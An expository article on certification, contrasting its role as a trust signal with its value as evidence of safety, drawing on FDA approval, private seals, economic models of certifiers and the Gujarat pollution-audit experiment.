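# Certification as a trust signal and as evidence of safety

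## What a certificate states and what the public takes from it

Certification is a statement, by a body other than the user, that a product, an organisation or a process meets a stated requirement. Aircraft, medicines, fire extinguishers, kosher restaurants and company management systems all have certificates. The body that issues the statement, the certifier, may be a public agency, a private company, or staff of the maker acting under authority delegated by an agency. Most people never read a certificate. They see a label, which is the mark, seal or grade that shows that a certificate exists, and they use it to help decide whether to board a plane, take a medicine or buy a product.

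A trust signal is anything that makes people more willing to rely on a product, whether or not the product is safe. A certificate can act as a trust signal, as evidence of safety, or as both. A good one does both, which makes the difference easy to miss. But a label can raise public confidence a great deal after little checking, and careful checking may not raise it at all. People have long asked how closely approvals sought partly as trust signals reflect real risk in drugs and aeroplanes, and more recently have asked the same about driverless cars and AI models.

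### Who certifies, and at whose expense

*Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, sets out the standard vocabulary and classifies statements by who makes them. A maker's statement about its own product is a declaration. Certification in the strict sense comes from a third party, which is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. ISO/IEC group regulators with users, alongside consumer groups and purchasing agents, and give no name to the statements regulators issue. People commonly use "certify" more broadly, as when they say that aviation authorities certify aircraft, and this broad sense is more useful for asking what any such statement is worth.

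Compliance means meeting a written requirement. ISO/IEC define a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", so it can be loose or strict and need not concern safety. Many of the best-known certificates in business concern management systems. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from what was then the international forum of accreditation bodies, lists ISO 9001, ISO 14001 for environmental management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A certificate of that kind is about how a company runs itself and gives at most indirect information about its products.

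Approval by a government agency is the most demanding form of certification. With rare exceptions, a company must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug in the United States. As the FDA explains in its consumer guide *Is It Really 'FDA Approved'?*, the manufacturer does the laboratory, animal and human testing, and the agency's experts evaluate the results. Drug companies also pay fees towards the cost of the review under a 1992 law. Approval means that the agency judged the drug's benefits to outweigh its risks for the intended use. Moderate-risk devices, such as dialysis equipment, can instead be "cleared" for sale if the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. Registration is weaker still, since it gives a factory no approval of any kind. Aaron Lottes, an engineering professor at Purdue University,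 told PolitiFact in October 2025 that many of the terms consumers meet have little or no bearing on whether a product is safe or works.

Fees fund private seals. In *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*, the legal scholar Jeanne Fromer (2017) reported that the American film industry's association took in over $5 million from rating films in 2012, and that the Orthodox Union made millions of dollars in profit from kosher certification in 2007. US trademark law forbids the owner of a certification mark from making or selling the goods it certifies, because an owner that did so might refuse to certify competitors. The owner must also file a copy of its standards, but these may be vague, and Fromer found little oversight of how certifiers apply or redefine them. One certifier gave out a "Made in USA" mark without checking where the goods were made.

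A maker's declaration involves no outside review. American food companies can decide for themselves that experts generally recognise an ingredient as safe, and they are not required to notify the FDA of that conclusion.

### Compliant, safe, acceptable

One label can blur the claims that a product complies with the rules, that it is safe, and that people may accept it. Cigarettes illustrate the difference. A company needs federal authorisation to sell a new cigarette in the United States, and gets it by meeting the requirements of the law. The FDA also states that no tobacco product is safe. A newly authorised cigarette is therefore compliant and dangerous, and adults may buy it. This causes little confusion because the dangers of cigarettes are widely known. Problems arise when the public can't see a product's dangers and takes compliance for safety, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

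When regulators call a product "safe", they mean that they judge its risks acceptable. The FDA says that no regulated product is completely free of risk, and it tolerates more risk when the potential benefit is great. It can properly approve a cancer drug that makes most patients ill. People misread that approval if they take it to mean that the drug is harmless, or that the same risk would be worth taking for a milder illness.

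Many people misunderstand what approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) means. *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) describes a national randomised trial that asked Americans, among other things, what they think approval means. Of the 2,944 randomly chosen participants, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects, according to The Dartmouth's *Study finds drug misconceptions* (2011). RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported on a survey by FDA researchers in which 24.9% of respondents thought that the agency approves dietary supplements, which it does not, and another 24.5% did not know. About 31% thought that it approves drug advertisements aimed at consumers.

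Patients may not be able to rely on their doctors to explain what FDA approval means. *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 509 American internists, cardiologists and oncologists. Only 41% claimed at least a moderate understanding of how the agency approves drugs, and only 17% claimed the same for devices. These are self-ratings, so doctors may understand the process better or worse than they think.

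People can also read too much into private seals. Fromer suggests that shoppers might take the Good Housekeeping seal as a sign that a product is generally good and worth buying, when it means that the product performs as intended. A subtler mistake is to read a relative standard as an absolute one. In her invented example, shoppers take a mark for light products to mean "under five pounds", while the certifier awards it to any product lighter than its rivals. The same mistake matters more with a mark for safe products, because the safest product in a dangerous class may still be dangerous.

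Some experimental evidence suggests that people infer protections that a label does not state. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (2024) tested competing security labels for internet-connected devices on participants who were not told what a maker had to do to earn each one. In the round on cameras, participants who saw more information on a label were also more inclined to believe that the camera had protections the label did not mention. Fewer than half (48.1%) could pick out the right definition of "secure onboarding", one of the factors that the labels covered. The answers came from a questionnaire, and buyers spending their own money may be warier. Still, the results suggest that adding detail to a label will not prevent misreading by itself.

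### Diagnostic value

How much should a label move a sensible person? That depends on how much more often safe products get it than unsafe ones. Call this the certificate's diagnostic value:

diagnostic value = P(certified given safe) ÷ P(certified given unsafe)

Statisticians call a quantity of this type a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, becomes very simple if one writes the belief as odds:

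odds of "safe" after seeing the label = odds before × diagnostic value

Suppose that 80% of the products in some market are safe, so that the odds before anyone looks at a label are 4 to 1. A lenient certifier passes 95% of the safe products and 50% of the unsafe ones. Its diagnostic value is 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9, and the odds rise to 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%. A strict certifier also passes 95% of the safe products but lets through only 10% of the unsafe ones. Its diagnostic value is 9.5, the odds rise to 38 to 1, and the probability is about 97%. In a market of 1,000 products the counts are:

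| | Lenient certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe products certified (of 800) | 760 | 760 |
| Unsafe products certified (of 200) | 100 | 20 |
| All products certified | 860 | 780 |
| Share of certified products that are unsafe | 11.6% | 2.6% |

A strict certifier's label and a lenient one's can look identical. Pass rates barely help an outsider tell them apart, since one certifier passes 86% of what it assesses and the other 78%. A buyer who mistakes the lenient label for the strict one faces more than four times the risk they expect.

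A certifier that passes everything has a diagnostic value of 1, so its label should leave the buyer's confidence at 80%. A "Made in USA" mark that nobody checks must be nearly as uninformative about origin. The confidence a label justifies also depends on how many products are safe to begin with. In a market where only 20% are safe, the lenient label raises confidence to about 32% and the strict one to only about 70%. So if a certifier has a good record on a mature technology, its label doesn't justify the same confidence in a new technology where most designs are bad, even if it checks just as well.

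This calculation assumes that someone knows the pass rates for both safe and unsafe products. The rate for unsafe products is harder to determine because it requires knowing which unsafe products the certifier missed. Accidents reveal some of them, but late, and independent retesting reveals others. Safety also comes in degrees, so the calculation depends on where somebody draws the line between "safe" and "unsafe". Even when the numbers are missing, the ratio is useful for identifying which number to ask for.

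### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in her 2009 keynote lecture at the symposium *What makes a Good Auditor?*. She distinguished trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which consists of qualities such as honesty, competence and reliability in the person or institution being trusted. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only when the recipient is trustworthy. Investors who misplaced their trust gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Misplaced mistrust also does damage. Parents who wrongly thought the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was riskier than the disease left their own and other people's children exposed to measles.

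O'Neill thinks little of opinion polls as a guide to whom to trust. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but neither figure helps anyone decide whether to trust a particular doctor or journalist. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called the popular aim of having more trust misconceived and said that people should want to place and refuse trust intelligently. Kieron O'Hara makes the same point in response to Francis Fukuyama, who praised high-trust societies, and Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust reduces the complexity of life. O'Hara replies that both are right only where the trust is well placed.

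O'Neill argues that audits can be useful by giving institutions a reason to behave well and by giving outsiders evidence they can use. She thinks many audits fail at one or both. Her most striking evidence is that polls showed trust falling over two or three decades in which accountability grew stricter. This is a correlation, and it is hard to interpret because, on her own argument, people may have had good reason to trust less.

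In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other areas. He argued that auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they examine how it checks itself, and the organisation learns to produce the records they need. Auditors can then overlook whether the underlying work is any good. Audits reliably produce comfort, and Power called them "rituals of verification". Because nobody has a clear measure of what audits achieve, scandals tend to prompt demands for more auditing but few doubts about auditing itself.

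Power's argument describes how an institution can go wrong, but it contains no error rates. An audit can comfort people and still catch most of the bad firms. Its diagnostic value might be 1, 1.9 or 9.5, and we can't tell which from Power's argument. Critics found other gaps, including in its account of how the effects of auditing persist and change. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to that criticism with a later model of how audit trails form.

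Despite these suspicions, there is a strong case that justified public confidence is a proper aim of regulation. A safe vaccine protects nobody if people refuse it. Buyers can't test most of what they buy, and *Food Credence Attributes*, a review of how sellers communicate qualities that shoppers can't observe, reports that third-party logos can win more trust than other signals. Fromer points out that marks let people buy from distant or unfamiliar sellers. Economists have even modeled confidence as something that approval itself produces. Better checking could not make trust unnecessary, because, as O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, guarantees are always incomplete and somebody has to trust the guarantor.

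Regulators also need public confidence to do their work. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, warns that the agency's legitimacy suffers if people think politics or lobbying decides approvals. It cites eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug that the agency approved in 2016 amid strong advocacy by patients. The agency's advisory committee had voted against the drug, and a senior official had overruled the scientific reviewers. The decision pleased one section of the public and won acceptance for the drug, but it put confidence in later approvals at risk.

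There is less disagreement here than there seems to be. O'Neill accepts that accountability has to inform the public as well as discipline institutions, and objects to splitting the work into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". The key requirement is that public confidence be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that rests on good evidence from trust that happens to be placed in someone trustworthy. A buyer who relies on the strict certifier's label without knowing anything about its pass rates has the second kind, and would have relied on the lenient label just as readily. A regulator who wants confidence to be justified must sometimes lower it by refusing a certificate or publicising a failure, which a regulator who merely wants confidence will be reluctant to do.

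Whether ordinary people can get usable evidence from a label is partly an empirical question. O'Neill is pessimistic, arguing that full reports are unreadable and that simple rankings, such as school league tables, are readable because they rest on assumptions few experts would defend. The trial by Schwartz and Woloshin gives some reason for hope. Some participants read brief explanations that a drug may have been approved for its effect on a stand-in measure, such as cholesterol level, rather than on what patients care about, such as heart attacks, and that the safety of a new drug is less well known. These participants made better choices between drugs, and telling them the facts worked as well as telling them what to do.

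## What economic theory predicts when an approval is meant to persuade

Certifiers choose their pass rates, either by setting a standard or by deciding which tests to run. Economists have asked what a certifier would choose if it gained when people accepted what it certified, and whether people who knew this motive should still listen to it. Their answers depend heavily on who runs the tests and who sees the results.

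### Persuading a rational public

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone with a stake in the outcome can sway a rational listener who knows about the stake. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) but must report the full result. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

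The prosecutor's place can be taken by an approver that wants the public to accept as many products as possible, in a market where 60% of products are safe. The public accepts an approved product only if the chance that it is safe is at least some level *t*. This level depends on the stakes, and it is 90% for people who would lose nine times as much from an unsafe product as they would gain from a safe one.

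The approver should pass every safe product, since failing one loses an acceptance and also makes approval less credible. It should then pass unsafe products until confidence in an approved product has dropped to *t*. If it passes a share *x* of the unsafe ones, Bayes' rule gives:

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4*x*) = *t*, so *x* = 1.5 × (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*

A public that demands 90% confidence gets a scheme that passes one unsafe product in six. If it demands 75%, half of them pass. In a market of 300 products, 180 of them safe, the counts are:

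| Confidence demanded | Unsafe products passed (of 120) | All products passed (of 300) | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 200 | 6 |
| 75% | 60 | 240 | 2 |
| 60% | 120 | 300 | 1 |

In the bottom row the public would have accepted the products anyway, so the approver passes everything and its approval carries no information.

The diagnostic value in the last column is the odds of safety that the public demands divided by the odds it started with, so the public's caution determines how good the certificate is. If an industry becomes safer and the public demands the same confidence as before, the certificate becomes less diagnostic. Suppose the share of safe products rises from 60% to 80% and the public still demands 90% confidence. The approver can now pass 44% of the unsafe products instead of 17%. More products are approved, but one approved product in ten is still unsafe.

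The approval hasn't helped the public, even though nobody has been fooled. In the courtroom example, the judge is right 70% of the time whether they acquit everyone without an investigation or rely on the prosecutor's investigation. Users of an approved product are likewise exactly as well off accepting it as refusing it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of the example hold quite generally. Listeners are certain to be right when they do what the persuader likes least, and they are only barely willing to do what the persuader wants. Every refusal by such an approver is therefore correct, so an auditor would have to review the products that passed to find any errors.

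The approver can pass some unsafe products without lying or deciding at random. If one unsafe product in six has a fault that only one particular test can detect, the approver can leave that test out. An approver that cares a little about accidents will pass just as many unsafe products. Suppose it gains 1 from each acceptance and loses 0.5 when the accepted product is unsafe. It still gains 0.5 overall from each unsafe product that is accepted, so it has no reason to pass fewer. If the loss is greater than the gain, it passes no unsafe products.

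The model assumes that the approver commits to a scheme in advance, can't alter the result, and faces a public that knows the scheme. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is often a fair approximation. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major biomedical journals consider only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a persuader with less power to commit can't do better than one with full commitment. It could do worse, because an approver that could quietly turn a fail into a pass would always do so. A rational public would then ignore its approvals, and a public that demanded 90% confidence would refuse everything. So even an approver that doesn't care about safety has a reason to let outsiders check its work.

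The theory's weakest assumption in practice is that the public knows what an approval requires. Rational people protect themselves by giving a lax approval less weight, but they can't do this if they mistake it for a strict one. Many Americans overestimate what FDA approval requires.

Members of the public also have different thresholds. If most people are satisfied with 75% and a few require 90%, the approver in the example above must choose between approving 200 products that everyone accepts and 240 that the cautious minority refuses. It chooses the 240 if that minority makes up less than a sixth of the public.

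Partial information can also benefit the public. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the work that followed, Kamenica (2019) notes that a social planner might make everyone better off by revealing only part of what it knows about banks' solvency.

### A certifier that lives on fees

A commercial certifier wants income, and it cares about acceptance only because sellers will pay for it. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that this motive can leave the public with very little information. In the markets he modeled, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

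*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through a simple version of the argument, given here with round numbers. Products are worth between $0 and $100 to a buyer, spread evenly. Sellers know what their own products are worth, but buyers know only that the average is $50. A certifier charges $50 to certify any product that isn't worthless. Buyers therefore assume that an uncertified product is worthless and pay nothing for it. They learn almost nothing from a certificate, so they pay the average of $50 for a certified product. Every seller whose product is worth something buys a certificate and makes no profit. (If the certificate were $49, they would make $1 by buying it.) Buyers would have paid the same $50 without the certifier, so its only effect is to move the sellers' money to itself.

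A certifier that honestly reported each product's exact quality would earn less, because sellers of poor products wouldn't pay to have their quality revealed. With these numbers, its most profitable fee would be $25. Half of the sellers would buy, so it would earn $12.50 per seller in the market, a quarter of what the empty certificate brings in.

A certifier can profit from a certificate that reveals nothing about quality only if buyers take a missing certificate as a sign of poor quality. Shoppers who have never heard of the seal, or don't notice that it is missing, still pay roughly the average price, so sellers have little reason to buy the certificate. The example also assumes that quality is fixed. If sellers could improve their products, a certificate that every product gets would give them no reason to, and a certifier might earn more by revealing some information about quality.

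Sellers may also not know how good their products are, which matters a lot for safety because a maker can be unaware of a dangerous fault. In Celik and Strausz's main model, which covers this case, a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they know but does too little testing to find out what they don't know. To draw out what sellers know, the certifier offers certificates at a range of prices and lets buyers see which one each seller chose. A seller who pays more signals a better product, and buyers pay more for it. Buyers also buy more of a better product in this model, so the information makes trade more valuable and the certifier can collect the gain.

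Testing is less profitable for the certifier because it mostly helps good sellers, who are more likely to pass. If the cheap certificate came with a serious test, good sellers would be tempted to buy it instead of the expensive one. The certifier would have to leave them some profit to keep them on the expensive one, which it can avoid by testing less. In Celik and Strausz's worked example, the most profitable menu includes no testing, even though tests cost the certifier nothing. This result depends on the fee being the same whatever the test finds. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should focus on getting certifiers to gather new information.

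Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the $50 example, a seller whose product is worth $95 gets only $50 under the empty certificate, so a rival certifier could attract that seller by offering an exact grade for a modest fee. Once the best sellers leave, the average quality of those who remain falls, which gives the next best a reason to leave too. Economists call this unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, point out that the classic argument for unravelling assumes all sellers know their own quality. If some don't, sellers who know their products are bad can say nothing and be mistaken for uninformed sellers.

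Competition may also push standards down, because sellers choose the certifier. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard than sellers would choose but tests fewer products. So theory doesn't settle whether more certifiers would mean better certificates. That depends on whether certifiers compete mainly for buyers' trust or for sellers' business, and field experiments on auditors are better evidence on this question than more modelling would be.

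### Coarse grades from an honest certifier

A pass-fail label doesn't by itself show that a certifier is exploiting anyone. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) found that even a certifier that measures quality perfectly and aims only to inform the public should withhold detail, provided that certification is voluntary and costs the applicant something. Few makers want to pay for a certificate that shows they barely passed. A plain "pass" lets a middling product share the reputation of better ones, so more makers apply, and the public learns something about products that would otherwise have gone uncertified.

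Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a dollar per point of expected quality, and applying for certification costs $40. If the certifier reports exact grades, a seller applies only if its product scores at least 40 points above the average uncertified product. If everyone above 80 applies, the uncertified products average 40, so a seller at 80 is just willing to pay, and only the top fifth of products get a grade. If the certifier instead reports only whether a product scores above 50, passing products average 75 and the rest average 25. The $50 difference in price more than covers the fee, so half of all products get a certificate.

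Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure how badly informed the public is by the average squared gap between a product's true quality and the public's estimate of it. They also consider an "honours" scheme, which gives a plain pass to middling products and an exact score to the best. Their formulas give these results for the example:

| Scheme | Products that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | none | 833 |
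| Exact grades | above 80 | 427 |
| Pass-fail | above 50 | 208 |
| Honours | above 40, with exact scores above 80 | 107 |

An application cost of $40 is high for a product worth at most $100. If the cost fell below about $31, exact grades would do better than pass-fail in this example, because enough sellers would apply for them, but honours grading would do better still. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that the best scheme in their model is always either pass-fail or honours grading, never exact grading. Asseyer and Weksler's work supports the basic idea that a less informative test can give the market more information if it persuades more sellers to seek certification.

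If certifiers use coarse grades to attract applicants, compulsory labels shouldn't need them. Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked this with a database of environmental labels. Of 174 voluntary labels from rich countries, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels did. For American home appliances, the voluntary Energy Star mark shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the expected energy cost. Five compulsory labels are very few, though, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen concede that governments may prefer to make a label compulsory where quality is easy to measure.

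An outsider who sees only a pass-fail seal can't tell whether the certifier is like the fee-seeking monopolist in Lizzeri's model or the honest certifier in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's. The pass mark is a clue, because the monopolist wants it low enough for nearly everyone to pass and pay, while the honest certifier in the example sets it halfway up the scale. But an honest certifier might also set a low mark if most products were good, so the clue helps only someone who knows roughly how quality varies in the market.

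The defence of coarse grades is weaker for safety than for energy use. Harbaugh and Rasmusen say that their model is not suitable where failing on a single attribute should fail the whole product, as when a test finds a hazardous chemical. Much safety certification works this way. Their examples also use squared error, which counts overrating a product as no worse than underrating it, although overrating is worse for people who use a dangerous product. Where the law already requires a certificate before sale, certifiers don't need to persuade makers to apply, so this reason for withholding test results disappears.

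### Approval that produces confidence

A government regulator can keep a product off the market, which gives it power over firms that a private certifier lacks. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator can require tests and forbid a product's release based on the results. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, a draft of an article published in 2010, they argue that this power may do more for public confidence than for safety, and that the confidence can be well founded.

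In the model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows the product's true quality, but the firm has a better estimate. The firm can pay for up to two tests, and everyone sees whether each one succeeds or fails. It can then apply for approval or withdraw. Both sides prefer higher quality, but the regulator requires a higher minimum quality than the firm does for the product to be sold.

A numerical example that fits the model's conditions illustrates the effect of the approval threshold. Quality is a success rate, such as the share of patients a drug helps. A better firm starts with evidence equivalent to 4 successes in 10 trials, and a weaker firm with 3 in 10. The regulator can't tell which type a firm is, and it approves a product only if the expected success rate is at least 41%. Without regulation, either firm would start selling at once and save the cost of testing. Under regulation,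 neither can get approval without a test. One success brings the better firm to 5 in 11, or 45%, which is enough for approval. The weaker firm needs two successes, which bring it to 5 in 12, or 42%.

A weaker firm with one success may try to pass itself off as a better one. The regulator can respond by refusing some early applications, just often enough that the weaker firm gains as much from testing again as from applying early. As a result, the regulator sometimes rejects good products and approves poor ones. The products that firms submit are often, on average, exactly as good as the approval standard requires.

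Although the disagreement is only about how good a product must be, it leads to more testing, which on average leaves less doubt about quality. Carpenter and colleagues then model people who use one product at a time, learn from experience and switch when another looks better. In their model, users switch more readily to good products whose quality is less uncertain at the start, even if the users are not averse to risk. Approval can therefore increase use of the products even if it does little or nothing to improve their quality. Critics of regulation usually predict that use will fall, because barriers to entry restrict supply and raise prices. Carpenter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that food regulation by American states was associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods.

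The paper's account of users is weaker than its account of firms. Uncertainty can make a new product more attractive to try, because a user can drop it if it disappoints and keep it if it is excellent. The paper's result, however, assumes that users lose something by abandoning a product. That assumption seems reasonable for a long course of medical treatment but much less so for a breakfast cereal.

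The model depends on tests that are observable and unbiased. If a product succeeds in 40% of trials, it has a 16% chance of succeeding twice in two trials. If the firm could secretly run five trials and report only two successes, its chance of getting at least two would be about 66%. The public would see the same two successes and be just as confident, even though the evidence would be much weaker. Carpenter and colleagues therefore make a good case for public confidence as a goal of regulation, but only where the regulator can see every test the firm runs.

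They acknowledge other limits. The confidence effect disappears if people think the firm has deceived the regulator or is colluding with it. They also assume that test results reach users, while in medicine even published trials often fail to influence what doctors and patients choose. And the model leaves out what they call the "exploding toaster", a product that seems fine until it injures someone. This is a serious omission for aircraft and other technologies whose main danger is a rare disaster. People can learn a lot about average performance from a handful of tests, but almost nothing about a fault that appears once in a million uses. If the risk per use stays the same while confidence raises use by half, accidents also rise by half, which is not an improvement in safety even if the extra benefits justify it.

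### Who runs the research and who decides

Approvers often leave the testing to the maker, as the FDA does with drugs. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a case in which one party, the informer, pays for the research and another, the evaluator, decides whether to approve the product. Evidence arrives continuously and in public, so both always have the same estimate of the chance that the product is good. The informer gains from approval whether or not the product is good. At each moment, it can keep testing, apply for approval or give up.

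Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing power, and match them to the history of American drug regulation:

- **Informer authority.** The firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. From 1905 a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't demand more research.
- **No commitment.** The evaluator can keep asking for more evidence. The FDA gradually gained this power after a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people.
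- **Evaluator commitment.** The evaluator announces its standard before research begins and sticks to it. The FDA could do this after the 1962 amendments that followed the thalidomide disaster.

Under informer authority, the firm stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the evaluator to approve the product. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, the outcome is the same as the one Kamenica and Gentzkow derived. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of being safe and the evaluator requires 90%. The firm tests until the estimate either rises to 90% or falls to zero. Because the estimate must still average 60%, it reaches 90% two times in three, and one in six unsafe products is approved. The firm gets this result just by choosing when to stop, without designing a clever test or committing to a scheme.

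An evaluator that can keep asking for more evidence will set a higher bar, since it doesn't pay for the research. But a higher bar makes success less likely and more expensive, so the firm gives up sooner when early results are poor. Some invented stopping points show the trade-off. Start again from 60%. In one regime the firm applies at 90% and gives up at 20%, and in the other it must reach 97% and gives up at 35%. Out of 1,000 products, 600 of them safe, the results would be:

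| | Bar at 90%, firm gives up at 20% | Bar at 97%, firm gives up at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Products approved | 571 | 403 |
| Unsafe products approved | 57 | 12 |
| Safe products abandoned | 86 | 209 |

An evaluator that can commit in advance will set a somewhat lower standard for approval than it would insist on later, because the promise encourages the firm to continue its research. Both sides gain from this, but the evaluator must keep its promise even though it would like to raise the standard once the firm has done the work. A firm that expects the standard to rise will do less research from the start.

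If research were free and delay harmless, an evaluator with a fixed standard could demand complete information and make no errors, while a firm with authority would get too many bad products approved. Henry and Ottaviani find that realistic research costs or harm from delay can reverse this ranking. When either is high enough, giving the firm authority yields the greatest total welfare, because firms then abandon fewer good products and the public gets them sooner.

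That conclusion depends on what goes into the total. Henry and Ottaviani add the firm's gains to the evaluator's and subtract the cost of research. Under informer authority, the evaluator gains nothing from the research because it approves at the point where it is indifferent between approving and rejecting. Someone who counts only users' interests would therefore not give firms this authority based on the model. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders and treats approval as irreversible, so it can't show how much the power to recall products would change the answer.

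An agency that cares about total welfare may want to prevent some research. If a drug looks unpromising but would sell at a high price, the company may run trials that are worth more to it than to society. Henry and Ottaviani show that the agency should set a high bar for approval to discourage such trials. In the United States, companies need FDA clearance to begin human trials. The FDA put 8.9% of 1,410 applications from 2013 on hold, and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

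In Henry and Ottaviani's basic model, the firm decides when to stop testing but can't misreport what it found. They say the model also works if the firm sees the results privately, as long as it can prove them and the evaluator knows how long the research has gone on. An agency that sees only the trials a company chooses to submit doesn't know how long the research went on, so a high standard of evidence protects it much less than the model implies.

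## Experiments on who chooses and pays the certifier

Firms that need a certificate usually choose the certifier and pay its fee. Measuring how much this distorts certificates requires knowing what an honest certifier would have reported, which is rarely possible. Researchers were able to find out in Gujarat, India, by sending a second team to measure pollution at factories soon after the official auditors had visited.

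### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, and some paid as little as 10,000. At those prices many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

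In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one.

The reform had four elements. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick its own. They paid the auditors from a central pool a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the cost of an honest audit and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, and the auditors knew the rate but not the dates. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured against the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per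 audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Across all pollutants, the results were roughly:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit when repeated | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
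| False reports of compliance | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. This estimate comes from comparing two groups of plants in the same season. That is more reliable than comparing the same plants before and after the reform, because any change in the local economy would have affected both groups.

The diagnostic value of these audits as evidence of compliance with the limit follows from the table. If the auditors passed every reading that complied, the value was about 1.5 under the old system, where they also passed 65% of the readings that didn't comply, and about 7 under the reform, where they passed 14%. Both values are lower if the auditors failed some compliant readings.

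The auditors' false readings were most often just under the limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 73% of the old-system plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. They reported 7% of the plants over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat readings. Some very clean plants also got a reading just under the limit, perhaps because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one. The reform made this practice less common, but auditors still reported 39% of the reformed plants in that range, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

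In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an old-system plant, so the difference wasn't simply a result of better auditors replacing worse ones.

Plants under the new audit system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. One standard measure of organic pollution in waste water had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 203, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Most of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top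 1% of readings nearly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

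### Why nobody knows which element worked

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms together. To isolate the effect of random assignment, for example, the researchers would have needed another group of plants with assigned auditors and no other changes, and 473 plants were too few to divide that way. They also expected some of the reforms to fail on their own. Without repeat readings, auditors could keep a higher fee or return part of it to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business even with repeat readings.

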